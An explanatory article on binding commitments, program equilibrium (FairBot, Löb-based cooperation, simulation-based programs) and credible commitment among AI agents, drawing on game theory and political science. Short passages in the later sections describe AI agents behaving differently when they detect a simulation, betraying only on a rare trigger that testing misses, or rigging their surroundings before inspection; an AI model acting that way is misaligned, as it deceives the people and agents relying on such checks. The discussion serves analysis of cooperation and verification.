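# AI agents that can bind themselves: cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and the risk of hasty, incompatible commitments

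## What is a commitment, and why does it matter in a prisoner's dilemma?

In game theory, a commitment is a step that binds an agent to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or would leave the agent worse off. Examples include signing a contract with damages for breach and, for an army, burning the bridge behind it. Economists and political scientists have studied commitments since the 1950s, mostly among people, firms and states. More recently, some researchers have turned to artificial intelligence (AI), because software agents might become able to bind themselves more firmly than people can, in ways that other agents can check.

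Agents that can bind themselves could escape the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a situation in which two parties both do badly because neither can rely on the other. But whoever commits first often gains an advantage, so agents might rush into commitments they haven't thought through, and these may clash with commitments others have already made. Two very small games show the reasoning behind both claims.

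### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose agents A and B each own something worth 1 point to its owner and 2 points to the other agent. They must decide at the same moment whether to send it over (cooperate) or keep it (defect). If both send, each ends up with 2. If both keep, each has 1. An agent that keeps its own thing and receives the other's has 3, and the agent that sent and got nothing back has 0. A's points come first in each cell:

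| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by defecting: 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Game theorists say that defection dominates. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 each they would get by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

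Talking isn't enough to get the two agents to cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper that proposed cooperation as a research field within AI. Both players already know everything about the game, so there is no misunderstanding for talk to clear up. A promise also leaves the payoffs unchanged. If A promises to cooperate, it still gets a point more by breaking its word, and B can work that out. Even if B trusted A completely, B would still get 3 points by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

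### Binding oneself

A commitment changes the payoffs. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer has got a better price by giving up his freedom to pay more.

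The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it and expects it to hold. A commitment is credible when the other parties believe that the agent will carry it out. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up options and gained nothing. Schelling also pointed out that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. A contract therefore binds only as long as the people who could release you from it can't be reached or have their own reasons to refuse.

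In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling counts several different manoeuvres as commitment. You can attach a penalty to backing out, hand the decision to someone who will want to go through with it, or remove the option of backing out, as a driver does by going too fast to stop. Dafoe and colleagues sort such devices into "hard" ones, which remove options, and "soft" ones, which change the incentives.

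A soft device works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose A will lose *f* points if it defects. Defecting then yields 3 − *f* against a cooperator and 1 − *f* against a defector, so A prefers to cooperate only if *f* is greater than 1. With a penalty of half a point, A would still defect. B can see this, so the penalty only lowers A's score. Schelling makes the same point with another game, in which any penalty below 2 is worthless and a sensible player doesn't take it on.

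### Unconditional and conditional commitments

Suppose A commits to cooperate whatever B does, and the fine is large enough to hold A to it. This unconditional commitment is a bad idea in the prisoner's dilemma. B can now choose only between the outcomes in the top row, where it gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. A gets 0, one point less than it would have had without the commitment.

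A conditional commitment binds an agent to act in a way that depends on what others do or commit to. The useful one here is "I cooperate if and only if you do", which rules out the two outcomes in the table where one agent exploits the other. If A makes this commitment, both agents get 2 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, so it is in B's own interest to cooperate.

Only half of that pledge needs enforcement, the promise to cooperate if B cooperates. In that case A would get 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so a penalty slightly above 1 point for defecting is enough. If B defects, A already wants to defect, because it gets 1 point instead of 0.

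Short statements of the argument tend to skip the fact that A can match B's choice only if it has some way of knowing it. Schelling noted that if the players move in turn, only the second mover needs to be able to make a binding promise, but if they move at the same time, both have to make one. People usually solve this with a contract that takes effect once everybody has signed. Two programs may also be able to solve it by reading each other before either acts.

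Conditional commitments also work in larger groups. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same, so no state has to cooperate alone. But Dafoe and colleagues think an agent acting alone will usually find conditional commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because it has to bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour instead of one act. This difficulty matters because unconditional commitments fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

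When agents can't make credible promises or threats, social scientists say they have a commitment problem. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, and both would be better off if the promise were binding, but neither can find a way to make it so. Companies can make binding promises because they can be sued. Textbooks list this "right" to be sued among companies' legal privileges, and it helps them borrow, since few people would lend money to a firm that nobody could take to court.

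### Chicken

The second game is Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs, again with A's first:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Neither choice dominates here, because A should go straight if B will swerve and swerve if B will go straight. So there are two equilibria in which one driver yields, and each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time, so they crash in a quarter of games and get an average payoff of 0.75 each. Talk again helps little, because a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard.

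If A rips out the steering wheel and throws it out the window where B can see, A can no longer swerve. B then gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so B swerves and A gets 1.5. Game theorists call this a first-mover advantage, which is the gain from committing before the other side does, so that the other side must adapt. A gets it with a plain unconditional commitment, the same kind that earns 0 in the prisoner's dilemma.

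Throwing away the steering wheel works only if B still has one. If both drivers throw theirs away at the same moment, both get 0, the worst result in the table. Schelling described the same problem in bargaining by post. Each person signs a binding letter, the letters cross, and the two are "bound to incompatible positions" with no sale. He thought fear of this outcome would deter some people from committing. That fear could also lead an agent to commit early enough that the other side hears of it before making its own commitment, which would start a commitment race.

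### How the argument reached AI

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, Schelling recalled that the idea of bargaining by binding oneself came to him as a graduate student, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory ("not the book itself"). He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. His 1956 essay already contains both halves of the present argument, that an enforceable promise can make a deal possible and that there is an advantage in being first with a demand.

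Political scientists have used the difficulty of making believable promises to explain war. War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one reason states fight anyway is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep to the settlement, with no authority above them to enforce it. He compares them to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

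This is close to the first table, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two states dispute a territory worth 1, and a war costs each of them 0.1. A state that strikes first wins with probability 0.7; if both attack at once, each has an even chance. Sharing the territory equally gives each state 0.5, and a simultaneous war gives each 0.4. A surprise attack gives the attacker 0.6 and the victim 0.2. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and changing the split doesn't solve it, because each state needs at least 0.6 to refrain from attacking and there is only 1 to share. In Fearon's general version, no peaceful division is self-enforcing once the gain in winning chances from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

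Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many real wars. He noted that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first did not reason quite this way. He found preventive war more common. A rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength, so a declining rival may attack while it still can. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that a large and rapid shift in power underlies both kinds of war, and that disputes over things that seem indivisible are also commitment problems.

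The rival explanation of war is that states misjudge each other, since each knows its own strength and has reasons to bluff about it. Fearon and Powell both accept this as a second cause of war, but Powell thinks it explains long conflicts poorly. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually have a fair idea of what the other side can do. This seems a good argument that commitment problems are real and serious, but it doesn't show that they are the only obstacle to peace. An agent that can bind itself perfectly may still misjudge an opponent who bluffs.

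Dafoe and colleagues applied this literature to AI. They list commitment as one of four capabilities that cooperation needs, along with understanding, communication and institutions (the norms and rules that structure behaviour). They note, as the earlier work does, that an agent able to make credible promises can also make credible threats.

### What makes an agent "high-commitment"

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. They have many partial ways, but most are ambiguous or only sometimes available. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and everyone knows it. Haggling would disappear, because the first firm offer would decide the outcome.

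A high-commitment agent is one that can make many kinds of binding commitments that others can check. The term is descriptive and isn't a standard technical one. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, suggests that AI systems with a much greater ability to commit than humans could avoid the common failures of human diplomacy.

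Each part of the definition comes in degrees. Firmness depends on how large the penalty is relative to the payoffs. A penalty of 5 points is ample in the prisoner's dilemma above, but if every payoff were multiplied by ten, the temptation to cheat a cooperator would be 10 and the same penalty would be too small. Range varies too, since an agent might be able to guarantee a payment but not that it will keep a secret. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the difficulty of checking a commitment will probably depend on the pair of agents involved. Two systems with a similar design or a shared history might verify each other easily, while a stranger to both could find it very hard.

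Schelling considered a population in which only some people belong to the "cross my heart" cult, and everyone knows who does. If a buyer from the cult offers $16,000, the offer is final, but if a seller from outside it asks for $19,000, everyone understands that he is only bargaining.

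## How can the ability to commit make cooperation rational?

Once A has committed to "I cooperate if and only if you do", B gets 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates out of self-interest. But A can match B's choice only if B moves first.

If the two act at the same moment, they could both make this commitment, but *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a logical problem with commitments that depend on each other. Suppose A and B both commit to matching the other's action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit these commitments, so the commitments don't determine what happens. If A commits to match B while B commits to do the opposite of A, no pair of actions fits. Similarly, no pair of prices fits if two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50.

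Kalai and colleagues propose letting a commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. They illustrate this with a divorcing couple who face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types, so the choice of lawyers determines the outcome. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, both get 2. If one spouse switches to a tough lawyer or comes without one, the other's flexible lawyer is aggressive, and the spouse who switched gets at most 1. So neither wants to switch, and the couple cooperate even though they play the game only once.

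### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can do the lawyers' job. Suppose each player writes a program and hands it in. Each program receives the text of the other one as its input, and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the idea its name: a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. He built on a point that the computing pioneer John von Neumann made in the 1940s, that a program is a set of instructions but also a file, which other programs can read and compare. The simplest program that exploits this cooperates only with exact copies of itself:

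```
CopiesOnly(opponent's program):
    if opponent's program = this program:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

(The program has to contain or reproduce its own text, which is a standard programming trick.) The idea is older than its name, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

Two copies of this program form an equilibrium. Suppose A submits CopiesOnly. If B submits it too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and B gets 2. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program defects, so B gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so B can't gain by switching, and by the same reasoning neither can A.

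This argument doesn't rely on repeated play, reputation or fines. It does assume that the players can't swap their programs or override the output once they have seen what the other side submitted. Something outside the game has to enforce this for the programs to count as commitments.

CopiesOnly is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, breaks the equilibrium. If A and B both choose CopiesOnly but B's programmer adds a comment, each program detects a difference and defects, and both players get 1 although both were ready to cooperate. If B instead submits a program that always cooperates, CopiesOnly still defects, and B gets 0.

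*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". You could give the program a list of approved partners, but then somebody has to decide beforehand which programs to approve, and the program still can't evaluate one that isn't on the list.

### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would look at what its opponent does and ignore how the programmer wrote it. The natural way to find out is to run the opponent's program. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proof instead, in a program called FairBot:

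```
FairBot(opponent's program):
    search for a proof that the opponent's program
        cooperates with FairBot
    if there is such a proof:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

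When FairBot meets another FairBot, the two always cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This case is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, which seems circular, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Slepnev's proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic: for any statement S, if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then they also prove S.

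By Löb's theorem, axioms of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that they can prove anyway. This is surprising, because you might expect that whatever the axioms prove is true, and that they could therefore prove the conditional for every S.

Suppose that two programmers have each written their own version of FairBot, and let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". The proof then goes as follows:

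1. Suppose S is provable. Then there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates and a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates.
2. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does, and the other way round. So both cooperate, which means that S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the text of the two programs and elementary logic, so the axioms themselves prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove S.
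5. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The argument depends mainly on step 4, so here is a sketch of why Löb's theorem holds. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms also prove that L is provable. Combined with L, this gives a proof of S. So S is provable and, by the premise of the theorem, true. This shows that if L is provable, then S is true, which is L itself. The axioms therefore prove L and, by the same reasoning as before, S.

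A similar argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and defects only when it finds none. The argument for mutual cooperation works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because no computer can search through infinitely many proofs. A usable version stops at some maximum proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that two copies of this version still cooperate if the maximum is large enough. Intuition is unreliable for arguments this circular, so it helps to have a computer check them. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) do this by formalizing the theory, including the limits on proof length,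 in the proof-checking language Lean. Some of their machine-checked theorems are conditional on open questions about how long certain proofs are.

FairBot gets only 2 points against a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The search for the second proof has to use slightly stronger axioms, or PrudentBot would fail to cooperate with itself. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and gets 3 points against an unconditional cooperator. So against programs like PrudentBot, an agent that commits to cooperate whatever happens does as badly as it did in the simple version of the game.

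The practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about an opponent's output if the opponent is something like a large neural network.

### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld found a way to make simulation work after all. His program, which he presented in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), cooperates outright with a small probability ε:

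```
Grounded(opponent's program):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program against this program
        and do whatever it does
```

When two such programs meet, A's program usually simulates B's, which usually simulates A's, and so on. But every run in this chain has probability ε of ending it. If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten runs on average. The last run cooperates without simulating its opponent, the run before it copies that, and cooperation passes all the way back to the start. So both programs always cooperate, even though each skips the simulation only a tenth of the time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, except that here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

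If ε is too large, the grounded program becomes easy to exploit. A program that always defects against it gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. With ε at 0.1, that is 1.2, well below the 2 it could have had by cooperating. Defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most 1/2 (the limit depends on the payoffs). The grounded program averages 0.9 against a constant defector, where FairBot would get 1. In return for this small loss, it doesn't have to prove anything about its opponent. It only has to run the opponent's program, which it can do without understanding it.

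But you need to be able to run it under realistic conditions. In the theory, a program gets the same kind of input in a simulation as in the real game, so it can't tell which one it is in. An agent that could tell might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

With three players, each run has to simulate two opponents, so on average it starts 2 − 2ε new runs, or 1.8 if ε is 0.1. The simulations therefore multiply and may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that their programs can then sustain essentially any deal that gives each player more than it could secure on its own. Without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation cannot sustain some deals.

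Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that the more robust programs cooperate with each other, not only with their own kind. FairBot and the grounded program do, for example, because the grounded program always cooperates if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the grounded program does, so Löb's theorem applies as before. PrudentBot also cooperates with them after a small change that lets it tolerate an opponent that occasionally cooperates with a constant defector. CopiesOnly still defects against all of them.

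All these designs assume that each program can read or run the other in full. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. The distribution can range from identifying the opponent's program exactly to revealing nothing about it, in which case the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. More informative distributions meant more cooperation, both in the equilibria that exist and in those the populations settled into. So even a partial ability to read other agents seems useful, at least among the programs they tried.

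### The commitment folk theorem

If programs can rescue the prisoner's dilemma, what else can they do? The general answer is a "folk theorem", a name game theorists use for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. (The best-known one is about games that the same players repeat indefinitely.)

To state it, you need the payoff that a player can guarantee even if the others try to minimize it. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because the worst B can do to A is defect, and A then gets 1 by defecting too. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least this much. No equilibrium can give a player less, because the player could do better by ignoring everyone's commitments.

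Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any individually rational payoffs the players can reach, including by randomising independently of one another. The proof uses a longer version of CopiesOnly that plays its part in the desired outcome if everybody submitted the same text, and otherwise plays whatever hurts the deviator most.

Kalai and colleagues went further by allowing the players to randomise jointly, which can matter a lot. In one example, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both relinquish, they get 0. If they randomise independently, the best equal payoff they can expect is 3.125 each, because they sometimes make the same choice. If they jointly toss a coin to decide who fights, each expects 5.

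Their theorem is that for any game with two players and finitely many actions, there is a set of commitment devices with which every individually rational outcome, joint lotteries included, becomes a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing devices. Several conditions come with it:

- Both players know the game and all the payoffs.
- The devices respond to each other, as the lawyers do, and every pair of devices leads to a definite outcome.
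- Commitment is voluntary. A player can always refuse to use a device and play the original game, and the other side's device can't react to which action that player then has in mind.

The proof uses simple devices to which each player submits a proposed plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the devices add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part of the sum, and use it as the draw for the lottery. Neither player can rig the draw, because the result is random if either number is properly random. If the plans differ at all, both players carry out their fallback actions, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect.

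The theorem also extends to more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate. The condition on knowledge looks like the most restrictive one in practice. As in Fearon's account of war, agents may fail to agree because each has private information about its own strength or costs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* notes that work on program equilibrium had neglected private information, and proves a folk theorem for agents that can also commit to reveal it conditionally. Kalai and colleagues say that they are mapping mathematical possibilities and that their commitment devices may not be natural in real life.

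### Mediators and contracts

Two mechanisms from ordinary life can also make cooperation rational, without anyone reading source code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of both and then tests them on AI agents.

A mediator is a third party that players can let decide for them. It sees who has delegated, then acts for those players according to a plan that everyone knows beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on A's behalf, which is the best A could have done anyway. So A never does worse by delegating. The mediator doesn't need the power to fine or force anyone, but it must stick to its plan, and the players must believe that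 it will.

A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between the players. Suppose A and B can sign an agreement that whoever defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

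Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would work, as with a fine, and if both agents are rational, neither ever has to pay. Signing is also rational if the contract takes effect only when both have signed, because an agent that signs can expect 2, while refusing leaves both in the old game with 1 each.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general result about mediators, contracts, repeated play and reputation. If every player prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the game, then each of these four mechanisms has an equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs from that combination.

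### When promises of payment fail

It matters, however, that both agents sign the same contract. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (working paper 2000, published 2005), Jackson and Wilkie asked what happens if each player can make binding promises of payment on its own. They were testing a common belief among economists, going back to Ronald Coase, that people who can bargain freely and make enforceable deals will reach an efficient outcome. In their model, both players simultaneously announce what they will pay the other, depending on what each of them does, and then play the game.

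Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma about a shared good. Contributing costs a player 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second adds 3 more for each:

| | B contributes | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Promises of payment seem to make cooperation rational. A player who stops contributing gains 2, so each player can promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out, and neither gains by stopping because they would lose the other's payment.

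But if B has made this promise, A can do better with a different one. Suppose A promises to pay B 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes, including A's own. B's promise still stands, and the payoffs become:

| | B contributes | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A is now better off not contributing, whatever B does. Knowing this, B contributes alone, because 0.1 is better than nothing. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and their combined payoff drops from 4 to 3. A's promise to pay for its own contributions cancels most of the reward that B had offered, and in effect binds A not to contribute.

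A simple test for whether such promises prevent cooperation is to work out what each player could get if it were the only one able to make them. In this game, that player could get almost 3 by paying the other just over 1 to contribute and contributing nothing itself. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium with definite promises only if it gives each player at least this amount. Here that would take 6 points, but the two players can produce at most 4. The remaining equilibria involve randomly chosen promises and are inefficient. Promises can even do harm in a game that already has a good equilibrium, because they give the players new ways to deviate from it.

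This is true of only some prisoner's dilemmas. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, a lone promiser would pay the other agent just over 1 to cooperate, then defect and keep just under 2. Mutual cooperation would give it 2, so promises of payment can sustain cooperation in this game, but only barely.

In the model, both players know everything, promises cost nothing to make, and every promise holds. Only the players' own interests can prevent a good deal, but even a perfect ability to commit isn't enough to guarantee one. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that institutions, such as restrictions on which contracts people may write, should arise in exactly these cases. They also cite earlier work by Kalai and Samet in which players who can adopt a binding agreement only by unanimous vote do reach an efficient one, given enough rounds of voting. Joint consent seems to be much of the reason ordinary contracts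 work, since A can't add a clause without B's signature.

### From a dilemma to a bargaining problem

Folk theorems establish that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that agents will cooperate. If B submits a program that always defects, A gets at most 1 whatever it submits, so two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium with a mediator, because if B defects without delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or not.

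Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players need a lot of coordination to reach any one of the many equilibria. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. If the two can talk first, they will probably do so, which gives talk a use it doesn't have in the plain prisoner's dilemma. But the buyer and the seller prefer different contracts.

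The prisoner's dilemma has this conflict too, since the folk theorem permits every deal that gives each agent at least 1. Suppose A commits to cooperating with probability 0.51 if B cooperates for certain, and to defecting otherwise. B gets 1 if it defects. If it cooperates, it gets 2 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, which averages 1.02, so it cooperates. A then gets 2 with probability 0.51 and 3 with probability 0.49, which averages 2.49. If A lowers its probability of cooperating to just above 1/2, it gets almost 2.5, while B gets barely more than it would without commitments.

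This deal is unequal, and it is also wasteful because the two agents get a total of 3.51 points instead of 4. Enforceable payments would remove the waste but increase the inequality. A could offer a contract under which both cooperate and B pays A 0.98, leaving A with 2.98 and B with the same 1.02 as before.

B can refuse A's unequal deal by submitting FairBot. A's policy cooperates only about half the time, so FairBot finds no proof that A will cooperate, and it defects. A then gets 1 point, less than it would have gotten by offering an equal deal. But B has to be bound to FairBot before it learns of A's policy, or A has to expect that it will be. If A's commitment is already in place and can't change, B loses 0.02 points by refusing and gains nothing.

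And of course B can make the same demand as A. Each agent then offers to cooperate with probability 0.51 on condition that the other cooperates for certain. Neither condition holds, so both defect and get 1. To see the whole situation, compare this demand with an accepting commitment, which cooperates with any agent that will cooperate with probability at least 0.51 in return. Two accepting agents cooperate fully:

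| | B accepts | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 2, 2 | 1.02, 2.49 |
| **A demands** | 2.49, 1.02 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs have the same order as in Chicken: each agent does better to demand if the other accepts, and to accept if the other demands. So commitment has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a bargaining problem, in which both agents want a deal but disagree about which one. Each would like the other to read its demand before committing to anything.

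## Can AI agents bind themselves in ways others can check?

FairBot can hold out against an unequal deal only because it can't change its own text and the other side can read that text. AI agents have neither property by default. An agent built on a language model can promise anything in a message and then do something else. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) treats such promises as cheap talk. Anyone can start and end these agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose.

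Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, describes six ways advanced AI systems might make their commitments more credible: designs that others can read, a central verifier, networks of trust, simple automatic devices, delegates with different incentives, and repeated dealings. She proposes three tests for such a mechanism. It should cover a wide range of commitments, including ones that circumstances don't already make easy, work for many kinds of AI system, and take resources worth less than what the agents gain from the deals it makes possible. She thinks none of the six clearly passes all three tests.

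### Reading another agent's design

In program equilibrium, an agent's own code binds it, and anyone with a copy of the code can check it. This works for nearly any commitment you can write as a program. The architecture of the most capable AI systems makes this difficult, because developers no longer write down these systems' behaviour as rules.

FairBot's code has a line that tells it when to cooperate, but a neural network has no such line. Its program mostly multiplies and adds, and the results depend on its weights, which are often billions of numbers that training has adjusted little by little. If A publishes its weights, B can run the network and confirm that two copies are identical. But neither B nor the network's developers can look up which inputs would make it defect. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),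 no one can say with any certainty how an AI would act in situations that differ from its training.

Leskelä compares reading an artificial neural network to reading the brain of a worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet years of studying the map of their connections have not explained most of what the worm does. A commenter on her essay questioned the comparison because, as far as they knew, biologists have the worm's wiring but not the strength of each connection, so they can't simulate it. An artificial network can be run because both are available.

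Another commenter suggested that agents could use this by exchanging code and running each other in invented scenarios, including some with an opportunity for betrayal. Each could then see how the other behaves without having to understand its weights.

B doesn't need to learn much from this in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is its better choice as long as A keeps its promise to cooperate in return with a probability *p* above 1/2. But if a betrayal left B with −1,000 points instead of 0, *p* would have to be above 1,001/1,002, which allows about one betrayal in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, B would need to see around 3,000 scenarios without a betrayal.

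The scenarios also have to be a fair sample of the situations in which A will really act, and this is where testing is weakest. As with Oesterheld's grounded program, the method fails if A can tell a simulation from the real game. And if A betrays only when it sees some rare signal, a random sample of scenarios will probably not include that signal.

B can avoid the sampling problem if A binds itself to let a particular network decide, on inputs both sides know, and B can run that network. B can then see what the network decides on those inputs, whatever it might do on others. A third commenter on Leskelä's essay thought this could be enough for a credible commitment in some situations, even though agents can modify themselves or build successors. Something other than the network would still have to make A use it.

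Leskelä herself is more doubtful about inspection. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to dealing with each other, so they may be better at credible honesty than AI systems that different developers trained in different ways. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because transparent agents can make more deals. But an agent could change something in its surroundings before opening itself up for inspection. The third commenter was more optimistic and thought that examining a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. Nobody knows yet whether this is true for very capable systems, and the long-run prospects for this kind of commitment depend heavily on the answer.

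### Third parties that vouch for an agent

If agents can't read each other, a far more capable system might be able to read them all. Leskelä imagines agents building such a verifier together, so that none of them can secretly bias it. It would examine an agent, probably including its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and report whether the agent intends to do what it has promised, but it wouldn't punish anyone.

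A verifier could cover many commitments and many kinds of agent, but it looks expensive because it has to stay well ahead of agents that keep improving. It is unclear how large that lead must be. If the verifier costs more than the deals are worth, the agents will stop paying for it. Leskelä thinks the expense might be temporary, since agents may need the verifier mainly during an unstable early period.

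A mediator that verifies an agent can also be bribed to misreport the agent's parameters if no one else sees them, as Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. The mediator runs little risk, because no single agent can prove the cheating. The paper's examples of mediators who exploit their position come from blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The operators who put transactions in order can see a pending trade and profit by inserting their own trade just ahead of it.

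A network of trust spreads this power among several agents. If A and B can verify each other, and so can B and C, then A and C can make a deal through B, even though neither understands the other. This takes little extra work where the links already exist, but which agents are linked depends on accidents of design and history. Long chains are also unreliable. If each link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five links in a five-link chain are right only 77% of the time.

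### Simple devices and smart contracts

Some commitment devices are so simple that anybody can see how they work. For example, an army might mobilise troops that would be too costly to recall, or a company might buy equipment that suits only one strategy. Such devices can be cheap, and it doesn't matter what kind of mind set them up. But their range is limited, because a simple mechanism can't follow the details of a complicated agreement or respond sensibly to events its builder didn't foresee. Leskelä adds that a clever agent might arrange the surroundings so that the device fails when it matters.

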